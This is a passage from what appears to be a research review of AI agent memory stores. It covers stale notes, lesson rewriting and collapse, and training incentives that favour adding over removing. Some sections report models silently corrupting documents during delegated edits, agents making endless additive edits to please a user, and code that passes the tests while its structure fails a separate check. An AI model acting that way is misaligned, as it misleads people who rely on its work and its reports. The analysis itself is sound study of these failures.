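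Dates again removed most of the harm, and removing every old version as well would have added only two or three points. The numbers in the test by Poikarayil and colleagues gave much less protection, perhaps because a year is a clearer cue than a number, or because their newer facts contradicted common knowledge. Until someone tests these explanations separately, dates are a good but not guaranteed remedy for ordinary facts.

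### The price of removing old versions

A system can remove an old version only if it detects that two notes describe the same fact. The table shows how often the top search result in *StaleBench* was current, with full names and with shortened ones.

| How the system matched notes about the same fact | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
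| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Similar spelling, for notes and questions | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Correct match supplied by the researcher | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Exact matching works almost perfectly on full names but fails badly on short ones. Notes in a working store are more like the short names, since one agent may write "the invoicing service" where another writes "billing", and even a spelling match wouldn't connect the two. Matching names in questions as well as in notes recovered about 12 points without any further information. It did slightly better than a system with perfect matching of notes, because that system still ranked results by similarity of meaning.

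With spelling matches, the store ended up with 467 notes instead of 995. This reduction matters if the store has a size limit, because keeping every note may eventually force out ones that readers need. Deletion also has an advantage when dates are missing or wrong, as long as reports arrive in the right order. When dates are reliable, showing them to the reader takes much less work and is nearly as effective.

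### Changes that nobody states

Dates help a reader choose between two values of the same fact. They help less when the new note never mentions the old fact, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. In *STALE*, Chao and colleagues built 400 cases in which new information makes an old fact outdated without saying so. Half involve an indirect change like the broken leg. In the other half, the new information concerns the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland.

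Each case has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another is worded as if it does, like the request for a bike maintenance plan. The last is an ordinary request that the change should affect, such as planning this week's commute. The table gives the average for the two kinds of change.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
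| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the conversations | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reading the conversations | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reading the conversations | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The first three models read the conversations in order, so they could tell which information was newer. They still often missed what the newer information implied, especially when the change was indirect. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of direct questions correctly when the new information concerned the same fact, and 69% when it concerned a different one. The wide gaps between models suggest that newer ones may do much better.

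Better search wouldn't solve most of this either. LightMem found the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions and still got 56% of those wrong. When the question contained a false assumption, it got 99% wrong even with the new information in its results. The three memory systems in the table all used GPT-4o-mini, which did poorly on its own, so some of these failures come from the model rather than the store. CUPMem's labels for stale notes helped it most on questions with false assumptions, but on ordinary requests it scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

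Not all of these errors come from leftover notes. A question that assumes the user still cycles would mislead a model even if the store had no note about cycling. Chao and colleagues showed that models struggle with unstated changes, but they didn't run the test with the old conversation removed, so their results don't show how much better models would do if an agent had deleted the stale note. Marking the note when the change arrives is still the most promising remedy here, because a reader can't learn from a date or a higher rank that a broken leg affects the commute.

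### Instruction files that agents read in full

Search can't keep clutter out of an agent's context when the harness loads an instruction file whole, because every line is included whether or not the task needs it. In their study of how people and agents revise Skills, Wang and colleagues found that loading the body of a Skill increased the tokens an agent used on a task by 50% on average. They also cite Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that project instruction files raised running costs by over 20% without generally making agents more successful.

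Growth after the first version added much less cost. A Skill's accumulated revisions lengthened the input for a single answer by 18% to 19%, and Wang and colleagues detected no extra cost over a whole task. In their tests, a new rule also raised the share of single answers that followed it by 41 percentage points across 16 open-weight models. For the three agents whose finished work people judged, the share of correct results rose by about 10 points.

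Wang and colleagues built every request around a new rule, so those benefits apply to tasks that needed the rule. Even on those tasks, about one in five combinations of rule and model used more tokens with no detectable gain. In daily use, an agent reads many rules that have nothing to do with its task.

Many harnesses reduce how much the agent has to read by showing it only the name and description of each Skill and loading the body when the agent asks for it. The agent may then never open the file it needs. When the four agents in this test had to decide for themselves what to open, they kept about half of the improvement in following new rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved just as much either way, while the three open models kept only about 38% of their improvement.

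## Whether rewriting by a language model damages the notes

When a language model repeatedly rewrites lessons from past tasks, the lessons usually get worse. Agents often do better with records of the tasks than with lessons a model has distilled from them. There is less evidence that rewriting damages pages of facts, where an agent can often change one value and leave the rest of the text alone.

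### Puzzles an agent could no longer solve

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that turn task records into general lessons and keep updating the lessons as new records arrive. The main test uses puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows several input grids with their outputs, and the agent has to write a program that turns each input into its output. The rule might be to keep only the largest object or to recolor everything inside a frame. The researchers built the puzzles from six ways of selecting objects and seven ways of changing them, so they can tell when a lesson mixes up different kinds of puzzle.

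The experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The agent received correct solutions to these puzzles one at a time and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it solved at least 18. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the agent failed after the one-at-a-time updates, but the body gives 54% as the share it solved, which fits the count of 10.

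The fall from 100% exaggerates the damage, because some puzzles probably qualified for the test through a lucky success. In ten repeat runs, the agent solved 55.8% of the puzzles after updating its notes from one puzzle at a time, and 70.0% after updating them from all the puzzles at once.

A larger test with a fairer baseline covers 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without notes, again over ten runs.

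| Notes | Puzzles solved in an average run | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The average barely fell after one round, but the agent now solved 22 puzzles about 83% of the time and never solved the other 11. Bad luck is unlikely to explain those failures, because an agent with even odds of solving a puzzle has about a one in a thousand chance of failing it ten times in a row. The lessons had made the agent more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. After ten rounds, it solved the 20 puzzles it could still solve only about 64% of the time.

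Zhang and colleagues also found in other settings that notes helped at first and then stopped helping. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 steps and declined through step 100. In WebShop, a simulated online store, one method scored 0.20 with no notes, 0.64 with lessons from 8 past tasks, and 0.20 again with lessons from 128. Input length doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers padded the puzzle prompts with other puzzles, to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

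### Keeping records or consolidating them

In the puzzle tests, an agent given free choice could keep a record as it was, delete an entry, or consolidate several records into a lesson. Under forced consolidation, it had to write lessons at every step and couldn't keep any records.

Given the choice, the agent quickly filled its space for records and wrote few lessons. It performed almost as well when it could see only the records as when it could see both, but seeing only the lessons was no better than having no notes. An agent that could retain and delete but not consolidate performed as well as one that could do all three.

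The repeat runs don't support the abstract's claim that agents free to choose whether to consolidate were twice as accurate as agents that were forced to. At step 400, free choice led by 49.0% to 43.2% when the agent updated its notes after every puzzle, but forced consolidation led when updates covered 8 puzzles (47.8% to 39.8%) or 32 (59.0% to 55.4%). Being allowed to keep records therefore didn't reliably improve accuracy. An agent that kept all its records and never consolidated them scored 76.6%, compared with 38.6% for one with no notes.

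Records also did well on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 91.1% of tasks when it had all the records and 51.6% when it had no notes. Three methods that distill lessons scored between 57.1% and 75.3%. On AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, the best lessons beat the best set of records with two of the four models.

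A model had already summarized each record in these two tests, so the records were not entirely raw. Evidently, a model can write a very useful note about a single task. The losses appeared when it merged lessons across tasks or kept reworking them.

### Frontier agents with full control

Weak models or rigid instructions might explain some of these failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave four stronger models a general-purpose coding harness, the largest available reasoning budget, and freedom to inspect, revise and delete their notes. The table shows how many of 50 puzzles each model solved.

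| Model | No notes | Peak | Step of peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then declined. GPT-5.5 peaked only one puzzle above its score without notes and finished five below it. Taking the highest of several noisy scores as the peak also makes any later fall look larger. Chance is a less likely explanation for the declines of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each fell by 11 puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without notes, although the paper describes every model as falling to that level or below.

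These agents could change their notes in any way, so the declines can't be attributed to rewriting in particular. The declines do show that a capable model with full control over its notes can still end up with notes that worsen its performance.

### Which part of the update does the harm

To separate the causes, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and varied only what it could see and do when updating its lessons. These are the scores at step 400, when the model was forced to consolidate its lessons after every puzzle.

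| What the agent could do with its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, rewrite and drop lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

In two versions, the agent could see old lessons but not rewrite them. These versions differed only in whether the agent could delete lessons, and allowing deletion raised accuracy from 50.0% to 64.0%.

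The default let the agent delete lessons as well as rewrite them, so the fair comparison is with the version that let it add and delete but not rewrite. Banning rewriting raised accuracy from 43.2% to 64.0%.

Hiding the old lessons from agents that could only add new ones raised accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%. A faulty lesson can apparently influence how the model interprets the next puzzle, even if the model can't edit that lesson.

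**Writing the first lesson.** The last 6.6 points are the gap between the records and lessons written without sight of earlier ones. Most of this gap may come from losing the working program code that those records included, since records in ordinary language scored 70.4%, almost the same as the lessons.

Banning rewriting recovers 20.8 of the 33.4 points between the default and the records, or 62%, when lessons can still be deleted. When lessons can only be added, it recovers 6.8 points, or about a fifth, because that version avoids the harm of rewriting but also loses the benefit of deletion. Zhang and colleagues cite the add-only version when they write that banning rewriting alone recovers most of the gap, but the claim holds only for the version that keeps deletion. They also call rewriting the most damaging single step, but its effect of 20.8 points is nearly the same as the 20 points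 from hiding old lessons.

The default's score had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across ten runs, and the paper reports no repeat runs for the three versions in the middle of the table. A difference of 6.8 points therefore means little by itself. The benefits of banning rewriting and allowing deletion are more convincing because they appear in all four settings the researchers tried.

| Puzzles per update | Consolidation | Gain from banning rewriting | Gain from allowing deletion |
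|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forced | 20.8 points | 14.0 points |
| 1 | Free choice | 11.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Forced | 18.2 points | 10.0 points |
| 8 | Free choice | 24.2 points | 6.0 points |

Hiding old lessons was less dependable. With eight puzzles per update, it lowered accuracy at step 200 by 2 points under forced consolidation and by 14 under free choice. The agent also had no way to avoid repeating lessons it couldn't see. It accumulated almost five times as many entries and eventually ran out of room in its context window.

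In these results, the harm came from letting the model rework existing text, and pruning made the notes better. The results don't favor leaving stale notes in place, since an agent can still replace a stale note by deleting it and adding a new one.

### How lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In one, the agent groups tasks that don't belong together. After ten passes through 19 puzzles of all six kinds, one store contained a single lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. A later puzzle required the agent to erase every object of one color. Without notes, GPT-5.4 got all ten test grids right. With the lesson, it looked for a frame, produced an empty grid and got none right.

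Sorting experiences into kinds takes time. An agent that was free to choose whether to consolidate its records needed 71 steps before they covered all six kinds of puzzle. An agent forced to consolidate had to generalize long before that point.

In the second kind of failure, rewriting removes the details about when a lesson applies. One ALFWorld test began with ten good lessons written by GPT-5.4, which helped a Qwen model complete 41 of 48 tasks. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, then rewrote the store 200 times as new records arrived. With the rewritten notes, the Qwen model completed only 22 tasks, close to the 19 it completed without notes. By then, 21 of the 38 notes recommended lighting objects with a desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks. Advice on how cooling food differs from heating it had disappeared.

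The third is overfitting, where a lesson fits the examples too closely. When the agent repeatedly saw puzzles of one kind, its lessons kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Some lessons were false from the start. In a run where the agent also learned from failed attempts, it wrote a rule about shifting strokes inside letter-like shapes, though none of the puzzles involved this. The researchers traced the rule to a fragment of code that recurred in the failed programs.

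The instructions probably contributed to the loss of detail, because they told the model to generalize, merge near-duplicates and replace particular colors with roles such as "marker color". Different instructions might preserve more, but the researchers tried to improve only the prompt for the agent that reads the lessons. An automatic search found a prompt that told this agent to treat the lessons as tentative hints, which raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%.

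### Context collapse

A single rewrite can also delete most of the notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that rewrites all its notes after every task, on AppWorld. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

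A similar collapse occurred in ALFWorld, where one update by GPT-5-nano replaced 50 notes with a single note. The text shrank from 48,506 characters to 1,960, and the number of tasks a Qwen model completed fell from 37 to 24 out of 48. Code could catch losses this large by rejecting any update that removes most of the text, but that check would miss updates that gradually drop individual conditions and exceptions.

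Full rewriting can cause collapse but does not always do so. Across the AppWorld tests, Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the average score from 42.4% to 51.9%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then built ACE, which avoids full rewrites. It stores lessons as separate items, each with counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, a model writes a few new items, and ordinary code merges them into the store and removes near-duplicates. ACE averaged 59.5%, but it also has a separate step for analyzing what went right and wrong, so small updates may not account for the whole improvement.

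ACE also needs reliable feedback. Without access to correct answers, it lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% on a task of labeling figures in financial documents. In the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, ACE was the best of the three lesson-writing methods on ALFWorld but scored about 16 points below the records. With GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, it finished 50 points below its peak. ACE doesn't reword old items, so rewriting is unlikely to have caused that decline. A more likely cause is bad lessons, which do harm even if nobody rewrites them.

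### Fewer rewrites and gentler compression

If each rewrite risks losing something, an agent should do better with fewer rewrites. Lee and colleagues tested this in *MINTEval* by giving MemAgent larger chunks of text, so that it rewrote its memory fewer times. Its accuracy generally rose, most clearly on questions about earlier states and on counting questions. Accuracy changed least on questions about current values, probably because their answers had appeared recently and had been through fewer rewrites.

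The puzzle tests support the same conclusion. With forced consolidation, accuracy at step 400 was 43.2% when the agent updated its lessons after every puzzle and 59.0% when it updated them after every 32. A larger batch also shows the model more examples of each kind of puzzle, so the gain may come partly from better grouping. Either way, occasionally cleaning up many records at once seems safer than rewriting after every task.

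Even a single rewriting pass can lose a lot of information if it compresses the text too much. SimpleMem condenses each chunk into 5 to 10 notes. In the short conversations of the LoCoMo benchmark, a chunk has about 4,400 characters, and Lee and colleagues reproduced SimpleMem's published score. A chunk of *MINTEval*'s revisions has about 184,000 characters, roughly 40 times as many, but SimpleMem still condenses it into 5 to 10 notes.

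SimpleMem also loses the record of which revision a fact came from, so it is hard to answer a question about a particular revision, such as revision 53, even if the right fact is in the store. On the code histories, SimpleMem answered 83.0% of questions about current values correctly but only 13.1% of questions about earlier ones. On Wikipedia, it answered only 7.2% of questions correctly even for current values.

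### A system that kept improving

Repeated consolidation doesn't always lead to a decline. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent, Hippocam, that condenses finished work into short messages and later condenses those messages again. The agent keeps the originals and can work back to them one level at a time when it needs a detail. Knowledge that the agent uses again enters the next round of consolidation along with the new results, while unused details gradually drop out of the condensed messages.

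On a stream of medical diagnosis and tool selection tasks, Hippocam averaged 81.7% accuracy over the first 150 tasks of each type, versus 69.0% for the same model without memory. Its accuracy kept rising through task 300 on diagnosis and rose slightly on tool selection. The agent received the correct answer after each task, which helps it fix bad lessons. Zeng and colleagues plotted cumulative accuracy, which can keep rising for a while after accuracy on new tasks has started to fall.

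Hippocam's results fit the view that consolidation is safer when the original records remain available. But they don't show that keeping the originals prevented a decline. That would require comparing Hippocam with a version that discards the originals.

### From lessons to pages of facts

Most of the notes in these experiments are lessons, which have no single correct wording. An agent may not discover that a lesson is wrong until it fails at a task, and by then the error may have spread into other lessons. The region of the invoicing service, by contrast, has a correct value. An agent that reads about the move to Dublin can replace one word, and another agent can check the result against the announcement. If someone enters the wrong region in June, a correct update in September removes the error completely.

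*MINTEval* provides some evidence that frequent rewriting does less harm to current values. The table shows how often four systems correctly answered questions about those values.

| System | State tracking | Wikipedia | Code | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, which overwrites its memory | 85.7% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 7.5% |
| Mem-α, which adds and modifies notes | 82.6% | 49.9% | 71.7% | 7.5% |
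| AtomMem, which mostly adds notes | 65.2% | 16.9% | 40.8% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary search over the original text | 66.7% | 36.7% | 81.5% | 11.6% |

MemAgent had the highest score of the four in three of the domains, even though it rewrote its memory about a hundred times for a typical Wikipedia article. On questions about earlier values, it scored only 28.8% on Wikipedia and 24.0% on code, slightly below ordinary search. However, MemAgent has the question while it reads, so it can preserve the fact needed to answer it, whereas an agent writing to a shared store doesn't have the later questions in advance.

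Other evidence suggests that the danger extends beyond lessons. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The errors were few but severe, and the models introduced them without warning. An agent that edits a long wiki page could likewise change the region correctly but damage an unrelated line. These jobs required extensive edits, though, so they probably overstate the risk of changing a single value.

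The way an agent edits a note probably matters as much as the note's subject. Qin and Lu's system stayed accurate by updating a single location for each object, while in Li's *User as Code*, repeatedly rewriting a person's whole profile lowered accuracy. A model can introduce errors into any sentence of a page it rewrites, but has few chances to change anything else when it only replaces a value in a fixed place.

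Two of the three failures that Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe could easily affect a page of facts. An agent might group the invoicing service with a similarly named payment service and give both the same region. It might also shorten "Dublin for European customers, Ohio for American ones" to "Dublin". The third failure, overfitting, has no obvious equivalent when the note is a single value.

A direct test would repeat their ablation on factual pages, with the same options to add, delete and rewrite. It would have to check both the fact that each edit should have changed and the facts it should have left alone. An agent could update the region correctly every time and still lose the outage contacts, and a test that covered only the region would not detect the loss.

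## Whether training gives models a preference for adding

Language models often add when removing would work just as well, including when they solve puzzles, edit text or write code. Training probably explains part of this. The evidence that training also explains stale notes in knowledge bases is much weaker. Reinforcement learning can make a model write more notes, but a general-purpose model that wasn't specifically trained to manage memory also mostly adds notes.

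A model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it with rewards, which make a response more likely if raters prefer it or it passes an automatic check. A preference for adding could come from the text, from what raters like, from rewards given before clutter causes problems, or from training that discourages destructive actions.

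### Addition bias in people and their writing

People often overlook solutions that involve removing something. Adams, Converse and colleagues found this addition bias in eight experiments (*People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, 2021), which had 1,153 participants according to Nature Asia.

In one task, participants had to stabilize a Lego roof above a figurine. They could add bricks for 10 cents each or remove one block so that the roof rested on the wide pillar beneath it. Around 60% added bricks, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Lego experiment shows our brains prefer adding. Here's why it matters* (2021). When the instructions stated that removing pieces was free, 60 of 99 participants removed the block, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*.

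Participants were also less likely to notice a useful removal when they had only one chance to see what was wrong with adding, or when they had more to keep in mind. So people seem to overlook removal rather than consider it and reject it. Agents may do something similar, since the models in Tao and colleagues' test readily deleted notes once asked to. But this resemblance doesn't show that the behavior has the same cause in people and agents.

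Human writing shows the same preference. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found words such as "add" and "more" occur more often than "subtract" and "less" in large text collections. One of these studies, by Winter and colleagues, also found that GPT-3 was more likely to predict "adding" than "removing" after verbs of change, especially verbs of improvement. A model trained on human text could therefore learn to respond to requests for improvement by adding something.

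Uhler and colleagues compared 1,339 people with 680 answers from GPT-4 and 1,080 from GPT-4o. In one task, the people and models had to make a four-by-four grid of filled and empty squares symmetrical with the fewest changes. In the other, they had to edit a summary of a news article so that the summary's length fell outside a forbidden range. Adding and removing took equal effort in some versions, and removing took less in others. In the summary task, the versions that favored removing required either cutting at least 6 words or adding at least 18.

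In the first study, people added in 57% of their answers and GPT-4 in 71%. In the second, people added in 54% and GPT-4o in 96%. The effect size (phi), which runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for a complete one, was 0.14 in the first study and 0.51 in the second. The table shows how often each group added.

| Task | Who answered | Equal effort | Removing takes less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, first study | People | 65.7% | 29.2% |
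| | GPT-4 | 54.1% | 69.4% |
| Summary, first study | People | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| | GPT-4 | 77.6% | 90.6% |
| Grid, second study | People | 69.1% | 40.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Summary, second study | People | 62.5% | 49.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.1% |

When removing was less work, people added less, GPT-4 added more, and GPT-4o barely changed. GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because the model rarely solved the tasks. Only 4 of its 170 grid answers in this comparison were symmetrical, and 28 of its 170 summaries had a permitted length, so it probably wasn't comparing the effort of two workable solutions. The evidence on GPT-4o is stronger. Of its 354 correct grids, 95% had more filled squares than before, compared with 47% of people's 255 correct solutions.

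Earlier tests suggest that the preference depends heavily on the model and the puzzle. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) asked models how to make two Lego towers of five and four bricks the same height, which can be done by adding or removing one brick. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 of its answers, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98.1%. When asked to make a palindrome, the larger Llama 3.1 405B added a letter to "abb" about 98% of the time but to "abab" only 67% of the time.

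All these models learned from human text, so learning from it can't be enough to make a model prefer adding in every case. Their answers are so lopsided that they look more like a stock reply to each puzzle than a general tendency.

The tests also leave out replacement, the option that matters most for a store. Uhler and colleagues discarded answers that left the number of filled squares or words unchanged, which would exclude an edit such as replacing "Frankfurt" with "Dublin". A model could strongly prefer adding to removing and still readily replace one value with another.

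The idea that models leave notes stale because they inherited a preference for adding from human text is therefore a conjecture. It would be wrong if a model trained only on text made most of the needed edits when given a few worked examples, and began missing them only after reward training.

### What raters reward

Reward training could teach a model to add if raters prefer longer answers. Suppose a rater compares two versions of a wiki page, one that gives Paris as the invoicing service's region and one that lists Paris along with the three earlier regions. A rater who doesn't check which region is current may choose the longer page because it looks more thorough, and training would then make such pages more likely. This is also conjecture as applied to memory writing.

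In some tests, models tend to treat "better" as "longer". When Uhler and colleagues asked GPT-4 to "improve" a summary rather than "edit" it, the share of summaries it lengthened rose from 76% to 96%. Santagata and De Nobili found that Mistral 7B made summaries longer in 59% to 75% of cases when asked to improve them. But the same association exists in human text, so neither result shows that models learned it from raters. GPT-4o's stronger preference can't be attributed to its later training either, because the second study also changed the instructions and the sampling settings.

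*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) connects a similar pattern in code to training that rewards approval. It cites earlier findings that human preference data can reward a model for agreeing with the user instead of being correct. In the paper's own experiment, a simulated user asked agents to refactor 60 small Java projects, ten times each, without naming a problem. Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. The projects were already in good shape, and most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn.

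The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, and their edits mostly made the code grow. In the 50 shorter programs, Claude Opus 4.8 added an average of 42.1 classes, methods and similar elements and deleted 6.6, while GPT-5.4 added 47.9 and deleted 16.4. The table shows per-project averages for two opposite operations. Extracting moves code into a new function or class, while inlining folds a function back into the code that calls it.

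| Model | Extracted, short programs | Inlined, short programs | Extracted, student coursework | Inlined, student coursework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.3 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 27.5 | 0.5 |

These models are much newer than GPT-4o, and they still tend to add. More reasoning didn't remove the tendency either. In a separate test with GPT-5.5, higher effort settings led the agent to undo and redo more of its own work.

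Training for approval can explain why the agents kept editing, but not why their edits added code, since an agent could also satisfy the user by simplifying. Some imbalance is also unavoidable, because small, clean programs contain few functions worth merging back into other code. Jiang and colleagues didn't vary how the models were trained or give human developers the same requests, so the link to training for approval remains an interpretation.

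Agents' preference for adding looks weaker in real projects. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,907 commits in which agents explicitly set out to refactor Java code. Refactorings that changed both the declaration and the body of the code shortened the class by a median of about 15 lines. However, this figure is for individual classes, and extracting code from one class often creates another, so the projects as a whole may have grown.

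Agents in these commits also rarely aimed to remove duplication, which was the purpose of 1.1% of their refactorings, compared with 13.7% for human developers. The human figure comes from an earlier study at Microsoft, so the gap may partly reflect different projects and methods. If the gap is real, it is relevant to knowledge bases, where merging notes is a fairly close equivalent of removing duplicate code.

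A developer could test whether training on ratings affects how a model writes to memory by comparing the model before and after that training. If it missed the same share of the edits it should have made both times, the ratings would not be why.

### Costs that arrive after the reward

A stale note causes problems in later tasks, so an agent rewarded only for the current task has no reason to correct or remove it. Short episodes (an episode is the stretch of work that a reward covers) could therefore favor adding even if nobody prefers long answers.

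Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks. Finding and revising the old region note takes extra steps, which lowers its chance of finishing the current task to 86%. If it only adds the new region, its chance stays at 90%. But the old note then misleads some readers, and the chance of success on each of the next 20 tasks that need the region falls from 90% to 88%.

| Expected number of tasks completed | Agent adds | Agent revises |
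|---|---|---|
| Current task | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Next 20 tasks that need the region | 17.60 | 18.00 |
| All 21 tasks | 18.50 | 18.86 |

When the reward is for the current task, adding scores 0.04 higher than revising, even though revising leads to 0.36 more completed tasks overall. Revising is the better choice once more than two later tasks need that region of the knowledge base.

An episode that covered all 21 tasks would include the benefit of revising, but the agent would still have trouble learning from it. The number of completed tasks would vary by chance by about 1.4 from run to run, roughly four times that benefit. Detecting the difference would take many repetitions, and a real episode would contain many other decisions that affect the same total.

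Coding benchmarks show that an agent can pass the current tests and still leave extra work for later. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to extend a small function that adds numbers so that it handled more types of number at each of three steps. In 17 of 23 combinations of model and setup, the agent copied the definition for each new type, although one general definition would have covered them all. The copies passed every test. Across all 21 problems in the benchmark, 13.3% of outcomes passed the functional tests but failed a separate check of the code's structure. A reward based only on the functional tests would score the copies and the general definition equally.

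*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on extending their own code. Agents based on 15 models built 36 programs in stages. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and the code it had written so far, but not its earlier conversation. The paper measures verbosity as the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%, so the agents were mostly repeating existing structures. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240. It wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of writing one helper for all of them. This resembles an agent writing another note about a region when the store already has one.

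On average, 44% of the agents' code was verbose by this measure, compared with 19% in 473 open-source projects. Verbosity also grew about seven times as fast per step in the agents' code. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because each stage in the benchmark adds a feature, while a commit in an established project may fix a single line. Telling three GPT models to avoid wasteful code lowered their verbosity by about a third, but it generally still grew from stage to stage.

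The agents' pass rate on tests of core functions fell from 65% to 36% as the programs grew, and the cost of each stage more than doubled. Clutter may have contributed, but later requirements may also have been harder.

Both benchmarks show that agents make later work harder, but neither varied how the models were trained, so they don't show that short training episodes caused this. That explanation is plausible for memory writing but still a conjecture. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model, rewarding one for single tasks and the other for a series of tasks that share a store. If both copies missed the same number of needed edits, short episodes would not be the explanation.

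### Caution about deleting

An agent might also leave old notes in place because its training discourages actions it can't undo. *Memory-R2* (2026) describes a trained system for managing notes, and the model's prompt calls for this kind of caution. It requires updates to be "SAFE, NON-DESTRUCTIVE, and FACT-PRESERVING" and allows the model to delete a note only when a new fact proves it false, not when the note is merely outdated. After the service moved to Dublin, a model following these rules could update the Frankfurt note or leave it alone, but not delete it.

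Other developers give different instructions. The prompt in *Memory-R1* (2025), an earlier system, includes an instruction to delete notes that new facts contradict. The cautious rule is therefore a choice by particular developers. A model trained under that rule might remain cautious when editing other stores, but this is conjecture, since the prompt isn't evidence of how the model behaves without it.

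The models in Tao and colleagues' test deleted notes readily, which also fits poorly with a general caution about deletion. Such caution would not explain why an agent fails to mark a note as superseded either, because marking a note keeps the old text. Caution could still matter when nobody has asked the agent to delete anything.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether agents leave stale notes in place out of caution about irreversible loss. Researchers could tell some agents that the store keeps every earlier version and tell others that deletion is permanent. If both groups left the same stale notes in place, that caution would not be the reason.

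### Training models to manage a store

A few research systems train models specifically to write notes, which shows the effects of rewards more directly. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Memory-R1 trains a model to choose whether to add, update or delete a note, or change nothing. According to *MMLA* (2026), the reward depends on whether a second model, kept fixed during this part of the training, answers correctly after the operation.

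This gives the model a reason to revise only when an outdated note causes a wrong answer. Suppose the store has the Frankfurt note and the model learns of the move to Dublin. If the second model can tell from the notes' dates that Dublin is current, adding a note earns the same reward as updating the old one. The better the second model is at resolving such conflicts, the less incentive the first model has to revise.

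The training formula in AtomMem makes this concrete. Huo and colleagues give attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward of all attempts at the same task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Imagine eight attempts, of which four add the new region and four revise the old note. If all eight lead to the right answer, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which to prefer.

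Now suppose the leftover note misleads the reader in two of the four attempts that added. The average reward is 0.75, so each attempt that revised gets an advantage of +0.25. The attempts that added have an average advantage of −0.25, so training shifts the model towards revising.

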